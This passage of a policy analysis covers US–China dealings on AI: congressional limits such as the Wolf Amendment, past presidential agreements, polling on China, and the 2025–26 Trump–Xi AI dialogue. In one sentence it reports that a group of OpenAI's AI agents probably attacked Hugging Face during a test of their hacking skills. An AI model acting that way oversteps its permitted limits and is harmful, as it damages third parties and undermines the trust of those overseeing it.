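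OSTP broke the ban within weeks. On 6 May its director, John Holdren, and China's science minister opened a day of talks in Washington on innovation policy, where American officials hoped to persuade Beijing to drop rules that discriminated against foreign firms. Two days later OSTP hosted a dinner for the Chinese visitors, and Holdren then spoke at the two countries' annual economic dialogue. Physics Today's *Holdren at odds with lawmaker over science policy contacts with China* reports that Wolf called the meetings a "blatant disregard for the law". The week's events cost OSTP about $3,500, including the time of nine employees.

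The lawyers disagreed about whether OSTP had acted lawfully. Armstrong (2011), in *Office of Science and Technology Policy*, told Congress that its audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), had found that the ban was clear and that OSTP had broken it. By spending money Congress had withheld, the GAO found, OSTP had also broken the Antideficiency Act. The GAO declined to say whether the ban was constitutional. The Justice Department had already told OSTP that it was not, at least where it stopped the president from conducting diplomacy. Its lawyers argued that the Constitution lets the president choose who represents him in talks with foreign governments, as well as the time, scope and aims of those talks, and that Congress can't take this power away by controlling the money. They said the same protection covered preparing for talks. The GAO knew of no court that had considered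 the ban.

Holdren told a House hearing that November that the Justice Department's opinion was binding on him, according to The Washington Times (2011). The talks took place and he kept his job, but Physics Today's *Holdren's China talks may result in big budget cut for OSTP* (2011) warned that his office might suffer. Congress responded to the talks by cutting the office's budget for the following year by about a third.

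The Justice Department's argument applies to diplomacy. A joint research project, or a programme in which American and Chinese laboratories tested each other's AI models, is harder to describe as diplomacy, so a similar ban on such work might be valid.

Congress later softened the Wolf Amendment. In the 2026 version, NASA or OSTP may deal with China if, after consulting the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI), it certifies that the activity poses no risk of transferring sensitive technology and won't involve officials linked to human rights abuses. It must send the certification to Congress 30 days in advance. Much else remains lawful, according to Caltech's guidance for its researchers, *Wolf Amendment For NASA Funding and Work With JPL*. NASA-funded scientists may write a paper with Chinese colleagues if one author works in a third country, and they may use Chinese data that is already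 public. They may not lend a Chinese scientist materials, even if no money changes hands.

NASA staff often avoided activities the law did not clearly forbid. They turned away Chinese applicants to a conference on the Kepler space telescope because it was held at a NASA site, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Wolf Usurps NASA Authority on International Cooperation*. Wolf himself agreed to let NASA resume some work with the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The Space Review says the law is "not an explicit ban" but has discouraged nearly all potential cooperation. The law's exception does work occasionally. After China offered foreign scientists samples from its Chang'e 5 moon mission in 2023, NASA got clearance for its researchers to take part in about two months, according to *Wolf Amendment Can't Curb China's Space Feats* (2024), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Science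 and Technology Daily.

Congress has lately pushed for a stricter reading of the law. The House Select Committee on China's *Select Committee Releases Report on NASA's Research Security* (2026) says that hundreds of NASA-backed papers may have broken it. The law firm Ropes & Gray's *US House Select Committee Releases Report on NASA's Research Security and Enforcement* (2026) notes that NASA treats Chinese universities as part of "China", though the statute does not directly say they are.

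No law bars the executive branch from talking to Beijing about AI. Several laws do affect parts of such talks.

- The Wolf Amendment itself covers OSTP, which helped to write the 2025 AI Action Plan. OSTP would need a certificate to hold its own AI talks with China, unless it relied on the Justice Department's opinion. The State Department, the Treasury and the National Security Council are free to go ahead.
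- Commerce must send Congress a quarterly report on its employees' official travel to China. If CAISI's staff went to Beijing to compare testing methods, the committees that fund them would find out.
- A law of 1999 forbids the Pentagon to approve exchanges with the Chinese armed forces that would create a security risk by exposing American capabilities in areas such as nuclear operations and surveillance. It restricts what officers could show their Chinese counterparts in talks on military AI.

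Proposed bills have gone further. In January 2025 Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced a bill that would have banned Americans from doing AI research with Chinese institutions, but it was aimed at companies and universities and would not have stopped diplomats from negotiating. The Securing Innovation and Research from Adversaries Act, introduced in May 2026, would bar people on federally funded awards from doing research with any organisation on a government restricted list. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence is on one such list, so American safety researchers with federal grants would lose an obvious partner. No bill to ban AI talks themselves has come near a vote, though one may exist among the thousands that Congress never takes up.

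### What presidents agreed with Beijing

Between 2015 and January 2025 Obama and Biden reached five main understandings with Beijing on AI or on problems close to it.

| Understanding | Legal form | Level | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber agreement, September 2015 | Political commitment | Statement of principle, with talks and a hotline | No state hacking to steal business secrets for companies; help with each other's investigations |
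| Woodside and Geneva, November 2023 and May 2024 | Political commitment | Official talks | Government talks on the risks of advanced AI |
| Two United Nations (UN) resolutions, March and July 2024 | Non-binding General Assembly resolutions | Statement of principle | Safe AI for development; help for poorer countries to build AI skills and infrastructure |
| Lima statement, November 2024 | Political commitment | Statement of principle | People, not AI, control the decision to use nuclear weapons |
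| Science agreement, December 2024 | Executive agreement | Below all four levels, because it leaves AI out | Basic research between government agencies for five years |

Obama announced the cyber agreement with Xi at the White House after his officials had spent weeks preparing sanctions over Chinese hacking, so Beijing had a reason to sign. Congress was sceptical but had no vote on the agreement. At a Senate hearing a few days later, John McCain asked James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, whether he was optimistic that the deal would end Chinese hacking, and Clapper said no.

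The agreement held fairly well for a while. In June 2016 the security company FireEye reported that break-ins by the China-based groups it followed had fallen from about 60 a month in early 2013 to fewer than ten. The decline had begun in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement, so the American indictment of five Chinese officers in May 2014 and Xi's reorganisation of the armed forces may have contributed to it. In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior official at the National Security Agency, said that attacks had dropped dramatically after the agreement but that China was now well outside it. By then the United States had imposed tariffs on half of its imports from China. It is hard to tell whether the hacking resumed because Beijing had never meant to stop or because it no longer had much to gain from restraint.

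Under the cyber agreement, private security companies could see intrusions and publish counts, so the public had some idea, without any inspection, of whether China was keeping its word. A limit on AI would lack this advantage.

Biden and Xi promised talks on AI when they met at Woodside, California, in November 2023. Critics said China would not keep its promises. Nathan Beauchamp-Mustafaga of RAND wanted Biden to warn Xi against using AI to interfere in the 2024 election. Markey complained that a promise between leaders did not go far enough. He and Ted Lieu, a House Democrat from California, were pressing for a law to keep a person in charge of any nuclear launch, and four House Republicans supported it.

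The delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI and the Chinese about American restrictions, and the two sides issued no joint statement. Eight days later the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 43 to 3 for a bill to give the Commerce Department clearer power over exports of AI models. Like the White House, the committee moved to tighten controls on the technology while the talks went on, but it did not try to stop the talks.

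No second round took place before Biden left office. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) calls the results modest. Asia Society blames a shortage of expertise more than it blames Congress. Both delegations consisted mainly of diplomats and security officials. Neither government had an institution that could both test advanced models and speak for the state, so the leaders' promise produced a channel that did not survive the change of president. Under this explanation, Congress still bears some responsibility because it decides how much money American testers get.

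China co-sponsored the American AI resolution that the UN General Assembly adopted without a vote in March 2024, and the United States co-sponsored the Chinese one in July. Both resolutions were nonbinding, and hardly anyone in Congress reacted.

The Lima statement was more specific. Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, say that the two leaders also agreed to keep AI out of nuclear command and control, but the sentence the White House published does not go that far. It would still allow an early warning system to use AI to tell a president that missiles were coming, as long as a person made the decision. The statement matched existing American policy, so Washington gave up nothing. Agreeing was harder for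 Beijing, which had suspended talks on nuclear arms control in July over American weapons sales to Taiwan. Congress did not resist, and the month after the statement it wrote into the annual defence law that AI must not weaken the rule requiring human action to carry out a president's nuclear orders.

The science agreement met the most resistance. In June 2023 Mike Gallagher, who chaired the House select committee on China, and nine other Republicans asked the State Department to let it expire. The administration extended it twice, by six months each time, before it lapsed in August 2024. Officials signed a five-year renewal on 13 December. They confined it to basic research, added safeguards for researchers and their data, and left out critical and emerging technologies, including AI. Gallagher's successor, John Moolenaar, accused the administration of trying to constrain the next one. The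 Wire China's *Kei Koizumi on the U.S.-China AI Competition* identifies Koizumi, then OSTP's principal deputy director, as the official who negotiated the renewal. OSTP was one of the two offices that Wolf had tried to keep away from China.

All five agreements went ahead, and none limited what either country could build. Members of Congress objected most to the science agreement, and their objections may have helped shape what it left out.

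The United States and the Soviet Union were more hostile to each other than Washington and Beijing are now, yet they agreed on more. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, locks that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon, and in 1988 scientists from each country measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site. Bucknall and colleagues use both cases to show that rivals cooperate when each gains from it. SALT II, a treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons, worked for some years much like a political commitment, although the Senate never voted on it. Carter signed it with Leonid Brezhnev in June 1979, then asked the Senate to put it aside the following January, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Both governments still said they would respect its limits, and the United States did not openly exceed them until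 1986. The Cold War is an imperfect guide, however. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reports the argument that the superpowers could agree to stop nuclear weapons from spreading only once each was vulnerable to the other and both wanted the same thing. On that argument, Washington and Beijing have not yet met those conditions with AI.

### The deals presidents never proposed

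The record may mislead, because a president who expects a fight with Congress may never propose the agreement. Congress then has no reason to hold a vote, place a hold or ban funding, and the list of completed deals includes only those he thought were politically safe. The political scientist Carl Friedrich called this the rule of anticipated reactions. If it applies here, the success of modest agreements shows only that presidents judged correctly which ones were safe.

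Officials at NASA have behaved this way. They refused contacts that the Wolf Amendment allowed, and one scientist at the agency's Langley centre was told not even to answer Chinese emails, according to Science and Technology Daily. But NASA risked breaking a law and depended on Wolf's subcommittee for its money, whereas Chhabra's team at the National Security Council faced no such law.

The dates in late 2024 fit the objection. The science agreement lapsed in the middle of the presidential campaign. Biden reached the Lima understanding eleven days after the election and renewed the science agreement five weeks after it, when neither could lose his party votes in that election. But the summit calendar may have set the date of the Lima understanding, and months of bargaining over data and the safety of US researchers may have delayed the renewal.

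Before the Woodside summit there were rumours that Biden and Xi would ban AI from nuclear warheads and drones, but they announced only talks. Fear of Congress could explain the difference. Yet Biden got a statement on nuclear weapons a year later, when Congress was no friendlier to China. Either Beijing had changed its position, or Biden had less to fear from Congress after the election.

It is just as hard to tell whether Congress kept AI out of the science agreement. Moolenaar and his colleagues would have attacked any text that included it. But the White House had spent two years trying to hold back China's AI industry and did not want to share the technology, so it would probably have left AI out even if Congress had been indifferent.

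Hawkish presidents may face less criticism for making deals with China. A Democrat who had rescued ZTE, or signed the 2020 trade deal with Beijing without asking Congress, would probably have faced more accusations of weakness than Trump did. By September 2026, some in Congress were pressing for an agreement. IANS's *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (2026) reports that 17 Democratic senators wanted Trump to seek common rules with China for testing advanced AI.

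The objection is strongest for verified limits on AI, which neither Obama nor Biden is known to have offered Beijing. An official preparing for Geneva would have known that a treaty needed 67 votes if every senator took part, that the US government wanted as large a lead over China as it could get, and that it had no reliable way to check what a Chinese laboratory was training. Any one of these would have been reason enough to leave limits off the agenda.

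## How broad and how firm the consensus on China was

The trouble a president should expect from Congress over an AI agreement depends on how united its members are about China and on what unites them. Democrats and Republicans could agree that Beijing was a rival while worrying about different things, such as lost factory jobs, Taiwan, the camps in Xinjiang or stolen technology. Members with different worries can easily vote together to punish China, but they may not agree on anything else.

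### Counting bills

Carothers and Sun made the broadest count, identifying 638 bills related to China in the five Congresses from 2013 to 2023. They treated a bill as bipartisan if at least 10 percent of each party's members in one chamber supported it. From 2019, bipartisan bills multiplied in every area they tracked, from trade and human rights to technology, defence and public health. The bills also became tougher. A resolution on Tibet in the 2015–16 Congress only "encourages" dialogue, while the Uyghur Human Rights Policy Act of 2020 imposed sanctions.

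Ten percent is a low bar, only about five senators from each party, but nearly all the bills also had the support of a quarter of each party. The paper also found that after Trump left the nuclear deal with Iran in 2018, no bill demanding substantive action on Iran alone reached even 10 percent. So the two parties were cooperating on China in a way that they were not on Iran.

Carothers and Sun also read 3,860 tweets about China by 63 senators: the members of the Foreign Relations Committee and a random sample of 12 others. The tweets were overwhelmingly negative. They are good evidence of what senators wanted voters to hear, but weaker evidence of what deal with Beijing senators would have accepted from a president.

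Congress looks less united when judged by cosponsorship in the House, according to China Focus' *Speaking With One Voice?* (2021). Members cosponsor a bill by adding their names to it, and party leaders have less control over this than over floor votes. One Democrat's bill would have made the intelligence agencies notify Congress if an executive branch official had disclosed secrets to China or another adversary. It won no Republican support, perhaps because Trump was president and Republicans took it as an attack on him. A resolution on Tibet drew 17 Democrats and 16 Republicans, but together they were only 33 of the House's 435 members.

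The Diplomat (2023) calls the bipartisan front on China "long exaggerated". Congress has put provisions aimed at China into the annual defence act every year since the 1990s, and leaders can present each one as a victory for both parties even though the act would have passed anyway. The Carnegie Endowment reports that members differ somewhat on policy but agree to a surprising degree on how much of a threat China poses. Both could be right, since members who agree about the threat can still disagree about whether to negotiate with China.

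### Why hawkish positions are cheap

A member of Congress risks almost nothing by introducing a bill against China. If the bill fails, its sponsor still gets a press release, and the companies and shoppers who would have paid for it have no reason to complain. The vast majority of the 638 bills never became law. CSIS's *Thunder Out of Congress on China* counts at least 366 bills with content on China in the roughly two years from January 2019, plus 75 non-binding resolutions. According to CSIS's *Congress on China* (2021), the number of bills rose sharply after the pandemic began, but only a few became law in 2020.

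Voting against such a bill is riskier. Republicans made "soft on China" one of their main attacks on Biden, and Carothers and Sun expect policy to get tougher because the parties keep accusing each other of doing too little. A member who opposes even a symbolic measure therefore gives an opponent material for a campaign ad.

Members of Congress also cite China to win support for bills on other subjects. CSIS's *All Bark and No Bite?* describes China as the motivation for a growing number of bills nominally about something else, such as the CHIPS and Science Act and the Inflation Reduction Act, a law on clean energy and supply chains. A count of bills that mention China therefore includes some whose sponsors mainly wanted new factories or subsidies.

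It is less clear that voters would punish a member of Congress for being soft on China. Pollsters usually ask what people think of China, not whether it decides their vote. In 2025, only 39 percent of Americans called limiting China's influence a very important foreign policy goal. Members may fear attack ads more than the ads' effect on voters justifies.

AI talks offer members much less. If talks prevent an accident, members can claim little credit because nobody sees what was avoided, while an opponent can immediately use a photograph of them with Chinese officials against them. A member could therefore privately favor talks and still have good reason to say nothing.

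### Four grievances

The best evidence on how the grievances differ is a July 2025 survey of 2,148 adults, reported in the Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Americans Reverse Course on US-China Competition* (2025).

Trade divides the parties most. Two thirds of Republicans wanted higher tariffs on Chinese goods, compared with 14 percent of Democrats. Public support for large cuts in trade, even if they raised costs for consumers, fell from 57 percent in 2021 to 34 percent.

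In the same survey, 53 percent of Democrats called promoting human rights and democracy in China a very important goal, compared with 30 percent of Republicans. Congress nevertheless passed its Hong Kong and Xinjiang laws almost unanimously, which fits the idea that members of both parties will support a measure that places little burden on their own voters.

Seventy-one percent of Democrats and 58 percent of Republicans called avoiding a military conflict with China a very important goal. According to Gallup, the share of Americans who considered the conflict between China and Taiwan a critical threat rose from 30 percent in 2021 to 50 percent in 2024. But *As Fears of China Wane, Americans Favor Greater Engagement with Beijing* (Kafura, 2026) reports that support for sending American troops if China invaded Taiwan fell from 52 percent in 2021 to 38 percent in July 2026.

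Americans come closest to a consensus on China over technology sales. In 2025, 68 percent wanted to prohibit companies from selling sensitive high-tech products to China, including 83 percent of Republicans and 56 percent of Democrats. Democratic support had fallen from 78 percent a year earlier. In May 2026, seven in ten Americans still supported a ban, according to NPR's *As Trump goes to China, what do Americans say about tariffs* (2026).

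Members of Congress split along different lines on different measures. Many Republicans opposed the CHIPS and Science Act, while only Democrats voted against creating the House select committee on China. A president seeking an AI agreement would therefore have no fixed bloc of opponents or allies in Congress.

### Deny China chips, or sell them

The sharpest disagreement of recent years was among people who all said they wanted to beat China. At a conference in Washington in September 2025, Sriram Krishnan, the White House adviser, proposed measuring American success by market share, which would favor sales abroad, including to China. Dario Amodei said that selling advanced chips to China was "mortgaging our future as a country". Lisa Su, who runs the chipmaker AMD, wanted to keep controls on the most advanced chips but saw an opportunity to spread American technology abroad. Senator Ted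 Cruz argued at the same event that beating China should come before regulating AI safety. Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* concludes that the race has become "an all-purpose card" that can be used to support almost any position.

Nvidia designed the H20 chip to comply with Biden's export limits. The Trump administration blocked its sale to China, then reversed itself after Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang lobbied the president in person. Security experts and former officials from Trump's first term told Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that the reversal was "a strategic misstep". Lutnick defended it by arguing that the United States should sell China enough for its developers to become "addicted" to American technology. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) notes that when the White House asked for comments on its AI strategy in March, no major technology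 company dared to suggest giving China the leading American AI hardware.

The consensus looked complete in March but had weakened by the summer, after a company with a lot of money at stake objected and the president listened. It held up better in Congress. In January 2026, members of both parties on the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 2 to give Congress a say over chip exports, although a Republican president had approved the sales. The main division on chips was between security hawks and companies that wanted the sales, rather than between Republicans and Democrats.

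Amodei wanted to keep China behind and Lutnick wanted to make it dependent, but neither side was arguing for an agreement on AI risk. People who want to sell more chips also have a commercial reason to dislike limits on compute, so the move away from denying China chips was not a step toward verified limits.

### What the polls found

Three organisations have asked Americans about China for long enough to show the change. Pew Research Center asks "Do you have a favorable or unfavorable opinion of...? China" in its *Spring 2026 Global Attitudes Survey* (2026). Gallup also measures whether opinions are favorable. The Chicago Council comes closest to asking about policy, by having people choose between "friendly cooperation and engagement" with China and actively limiting the growth of its power.

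| Series | Before the steepest fall | Lowest point | Latest | Latest available party split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew: favorable to China | 38% (2018) | 14% (2023) | 27% (March 2026) | Republicans 18%, Democrats 34% |
| Gallup: favorable to China | 53% (2018) | 15% (2023) | 34% (February 2026) | Republicans 18%, Democrats 42% |
| Chicago Council: cooperation and engagement | 68% (2019) | 40% (2024) | 57% (July 2026) | Republicans 33%, Democrats 66% (2025) |

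The Gallup split comes from *Americans' Views of Canada, Great Britain Drop to New Lows* (Gallup, 2026), and the Pew split comes from *Americans' views of China have grown somewhat more positive in recent years* (Silver and Clancy, 2026). Pew counts people who lean toward a party as members of it.

Pew's series exaggerates the fall in Americans' opinion of China because Pew interviewed people by telephone until 2020 and has used an online panel since. Pew used both methods in the spring of 2020, and 66 percent of people gave an unfavorable opinion by telephone, against 79 percent online. Most of the apparent 19-point rise, from 60 percent unfavorable in 2019 to 79 percent in 2020, may therefore come from the change of method. Gallup's figures also show a steep fall, so opinion did sour, but the size of the measured change depends on the polling method.

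When Pew asked Americans whether China was a partner, a competitor or an enemy, the share choosing "enemy" fell from 35 percent in January 2022 to 25 percent that spring. Russia invaded Ukraine in between, and people may have been comparing China with a country that had just started a war. In January 2026, 28 percent chose "enemy" and 60 percent chose "competitor".

The Star's *Rise in Republicans wary of China as bipartisan agreement lessens* (2026) says that Republicans, Democrats and independents had similar views until the mid-to-late 2010s and then diverged. But on Pew's question the partisan gap was already 17 points in 2015, narrowed to three in 2018 and was 16 in 2026. Republicans also differ by age, with 55 percent of those aged 50 and over calling China an enemy, compared with 32 percent of younger ones.

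The latest softening has reached part of the Republican Party. Kafura reports that 57 percent of Republicans outside Trump's Make America Great Again (MAGA) movement now favor cooperation and engagement, while 63 percent of MAGA Republicans want to limit China's power. MAGA supporters make up 61 percent of Republicans, so a Republican in Congress still risks more with his own party's voters by looking friendly to Beijing than by looking hostile.

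Americans still regard China as a danger. The Reagan Institute (2026) finds that people in both parties clearly see a threat from China, and increasingly see it as a danger to their own communities. In NPR's May poll, 58 percent called China a rival or an adversary. But YouGov found that 35 percent wanted closer relations with China and only 15 percent wanted more distant ones.

### Did politicians lead or follow?

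Political leaders turned against engagement with China before the public did. The Trump administration declared engagement a failure in December 2017. Two months later, Gallup recorded its highest rating for China since the 1989 Tiananmen Square killings. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Poll* (2018) found that only 39 percent of Americans considered China's rise a critical threat, with little difference between the parties. In 2019, after a year of tariffs, 68 percent still preferred engagement. Sutter (2024) argues that Congress played a central part in raising awareness of the danger from Beijing.

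Carothers and Sun put more weight on events such as the detentions in Xinjiang, which they say changed the minds of both lawmakers and the public, and they don't regard Trump as the main cause. Polling of Democrats partly supports this view. In Pew's polls, favorable opinions of China fell 17 points among Republicans between spring 2018 and spring 2019, and 10 points among Democrats, who were not taking their cue from Trump. The polls don't show whether Democrats were reacting to events or to their own party's leaders, who had also turned hawkish.

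The pandemic probably moved opinion more than anything officials said. In Gallup's polling, the share of Americans with a favorable view of China fell from 33 percent in February 2020 to 20 percent a year later, and the share naming it as America's greatest enemy rose from 22 to 45 percent. But the economic grievance predates the pandemic. In 2013, 52 percent of Americans already called China's economic power a critical threat, a larger share than in 2018.

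Public support for engagement then rose from 40 percent in 2024 to 53 percent in July 2025, even as Trump was raising tariffs. The Council suggests that Democrats may not trust Trump to handle the competition with China that they had accepted under Biden, that they worry more about problems at home, and that tariffs had raised prices. If dislike of Trump explains much of the change, some of it could disappear under a Democratic president. Negotiators can't rely much on a majority that formed in a year, but the hawkish majority of 2024 didn't last either.

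### Cooperation on AI

Pollsters have asked about AI, about China, and sometimes about the AI race between the US and China, but seldom about an agreement between the two countries. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports an October survey by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC. About eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Just under half said the same about competing with China, which Republicans rated as more important than Democrats did.

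People in a September survey of 2,051 adults wanted AI developed more slowly but also thought the United States must develop it faster than China, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026). Both could happen if China also slowed down, and a mutual limit is one way to achieve that. But neither survey's published results include a question about cooperating with China on AI, so counting these people as supporters of a deal would be a guess.

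The closest substitute is the Council's 2025 question about working with China on issues of common concern. Sixty-six percent of Democrats but only 23 percent of Republicans called this very important. The question covers any shared problem, from climate change to arms control, and someone who calls cooperation "somewhat important" may still be happy for officials to talk. Still, the gap between the parties suggests that Republican voters would be harder to win over.

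The same survey shows why support for restrictions is a poor measure of opposition to talks. It found that 68 percent of Americans supported banning high-tech sales and 53 percent supported cooperation and engagement. If the Council put both questions to the same people, at least 21 percent must have wanted both, and the overlap could be much larger.

There is even less evidence of what Congress thinks about AI agreements with China. Its members have voted repeatedly on sanctions, investment and chips, but not, as far as is known, on talks about AI risk. Seventeen Democratic senators asked Trump to seek common testing rules with China, so some members want an agreement, but it is unclear how many would oppose one. A useful poll would ask whether the United States should accept limits on its own AI companies if China accepted the same limits and inspectors could check both, and then ask separately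 about talks without limits. Without such answers from voters or members, the hundreds of bills against China are good evidence that Congress wanted to restrict Beijing, but not that it would have opposed talks about AI risk.

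## What happened when the White House softened in 2025 and 2026

Donald Trump's second term comes close to a test of what prevents US–China agreements. From late 2025 he sought better relations with Xi Jinping, while Congress kept criticising Beijing, and officials, senators and companies kept describing AI as a race. If hostility in Congress or talk of a race had been enough to prevent any agreement on AI, Washington and Beijing should have reached none.

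The softening is a rough experiment because tariffs, public opinion and AI itself were all changing in the same months. It also covers only one president, Trump. His party's slim majorities in both houses gave its members a reason to challenge him less.

### Chips and tariffs in 2025

On 20 January 2025, the day Trump took office, DeepSeek released a reasoning model that seemed to bring China within months of the best American systems. A week later, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day. Trump called the release a "wake-up call" for American industry and said it should focus on "competing to win".

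Trump showed no interest in talks. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) quotes a Biden official who had urged Trump's team to continue the dialogue begun in Geneva and described its view as "far more laissez-faire". Biden officials have a motive to portray their successors this way, but the two governments held no formal AI talks that year.

Chip policy swung between denying China chips and allowing their sale. In April 2025 the Commerce Department blocked sales of Nvidia's H20, as tariffs on Chinese goods climbed to 145 percent. In May, according to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026), it announced that it would not enforce Biden's AI Diffusion Rule, which would have rationed advanced chips among most countries. In July it reversed the H20 decision, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 percent of its revenue from those sales. Officials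 who believed these chips would decide a race to AGI would be unlikely to allow the sales in exchange for a share of the revenue. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick defended the sales by saying that the H20 was only Nvidia's fourth-best chip.

In October 2025 negotiators in Kuala Lumpur agreed to a trade truce that suspended some tariffs and other trade restrictions until 10 November 2026, according to *中國商務部談論中美經貿磋商成果* (2026), a report from the Hong Kong news site HK01. Beijing suspended new controls on rare earths, the metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. In return, Washington suspended a rule that extended its blacklist to any company at least half owned by a listed one, though it had been calling such rules a matter of national security.

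Trump and Xi confirmed the truce in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October. In Beijing's account of the meeting, Xi named AI as one of several promising areas for cooperation. The truce held, but nothing came of Xi's suggestion for more than six months.

In December 2025 Trump said that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a far stronger chip than the H20, if the US government received a quarter of the revenue. Washington granted licences for these sales in May 2026. Nvidia reported that H200 sales in China made up less than 1 percent of its data-centre revenue in the second quarter, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent attributed the weak orders to China's effort to build its own chips. Beijing did not want the H200 enough for Washington to get much in return for it.

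### The Sanders panel and the Beijing summit

In April 2026, Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont who sits with the Democrats, held a panel on the dangers of AI that tested how much contact with Chinese experts Washington would tolerate. It lasted about 75 minutes, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists* (2026). Zeng Yi, who runs the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, and Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who chairs China's national expert committee on AI governance, joined online from China. Max Tegmark of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and David Krueger of the University of Montreal also spoke. All four agreed that prominent scientists had not overstated the danger of AI wiping out humanity. Xue called international efforts to govern AI fragmented, and blamed uncertainty about the risks and tension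 between the United States and China.

Bessent and the investor Marc Andreessen criticised Sanders for including the Chinese scientists. Sanders replied that if Trump could sit down with Xi, leading scientists from the two countries could sit down too, according to Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026).

Fox News' *Bernie Sanders' plans to schmooze with top Beijing AI experts ignites backlash* (2026) gives the critics' reasons. Representative Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, complained that Sanders wanted to give China a seat at the table just after Beijing had blocked Meta's $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI start-up. Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, said he respected Sanders' concerns about AI but objected to discussing them with the Communist Party. Neither argument depends on who reaches AGI first. Other critics,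 including some in the White House and the data-centre industry, did appeal to the AI race, objecting that Sanders' bill to halt the building of data centres would make America lose its lead.

The row is good evidence for the account that puts hostility first, because a senator suffered politically just for wanting a discussion. But it did not stop the president from flying to Beijing two weeks later.

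Officials had already been quietly discussing reviving talks on an emergency channel, according to *Fears of an AI breakthrough*. They said Anthropic's new model, Mythos, had alarmed both capitals. On the Sunday before the trip, a senior administration official told reporters that the White House wanted a line of communication on AI like those it had in many other areas. The former Biden official said everything had "changed in the past few weeks".

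On 19 May, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that Trump and Xi had agreed to hold talks between their governments on AI. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) gives no date, agenda or names for the talks. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) opens instead with stability for businesses and consumers, and a new "constructive relationship of strategic stability" between the two countries. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a forum of specialists on American and Chinese technology, calls the promise of the new channels uncertain.

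Chips and Taiwan came up on the same trip. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, was not among the 16 business leaders on the White House's first list, but he boarded the president's plane when it refuelled in Alaska. Fudan University reports that Nvidia sources told the Chinese news outlet Caixin this had been arranged two days earlier. After the summit, Washington paused a record $14 billion arms sale to Taiwan, and Trump described such sales as a "very good negotiating chip". Hawks had far more reason to object to the pause than to a promise of AI talks, which may help explain why Congress gave the talks so little attention.

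### From May to the September state visit

It took four months for the promise to lead to a meeting. In the meantime, senators of both parties warned at a June hearing that America could lose its technological edge to China unless it strengthened safeguards on AI, according to IANS's *AI race with China takes centre stage in US Senate hearing* (2026). Lobbyists had used the same idea of a race with China to argue against regulation. That same week Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, asked the Justice Department to investigate a campaign against American data centres that he linked to China, according to Nomani's *Sen Tom Cotton urges DOJ to probe Chinese bid* (2026).

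In July a group of OpenAI's AI agents probably attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI published a technical report on the attack in August.

The AI dialogue finally started as part of the trade negotiations. The two countries' lead trade negotiators, Bessent and Chinese vice premier He Lifeng, held talks in New York and Washington from 20 to 23 September. China's Commerce Ministry says the two sides set up the AI dialogue under the existing trade consultation mechanism and held its first session during those talks, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. The ministry counted the dialogue among ten results, which also included tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods in each direction and an extension of the truce to 10 January 2027, according to Global Times' *China announces 10 outcomes from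 latest trade talks with US*.

Xi and Trump met at the White House on 24 September. The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) reports that Xi urged safeguards on AI while Trump resisted curbs. In the Chinese account, as described in Stan's *'Always under human control'* (2026), Xi offered to continue the dialogue and work jointly against the misuse of AI.

The White House announced the results late the next evening in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) followed within a day. The two accounts agree closely, except that one uses the term "super intelligence" and the other "AI". Both describe a dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next round due by the end of November, and a channel for incidents.

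Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, reports that the American side had proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security. Such a system would leave out most of the accidents that worry safety researchers. Neither Stan nor Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, defines an incident, and Berkowitz notes that it is also unclear what each side would have to tell the other.

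Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, soon wrote that the talks "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The United States has also asked the G20, a group of the world's largest economies, not to govern AI. The G20 includes America's closest allies, so hostility to China can't be the whole reason for this position. The administration dislikes international rules on AI even when allies help write them.

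### What Congress did about it

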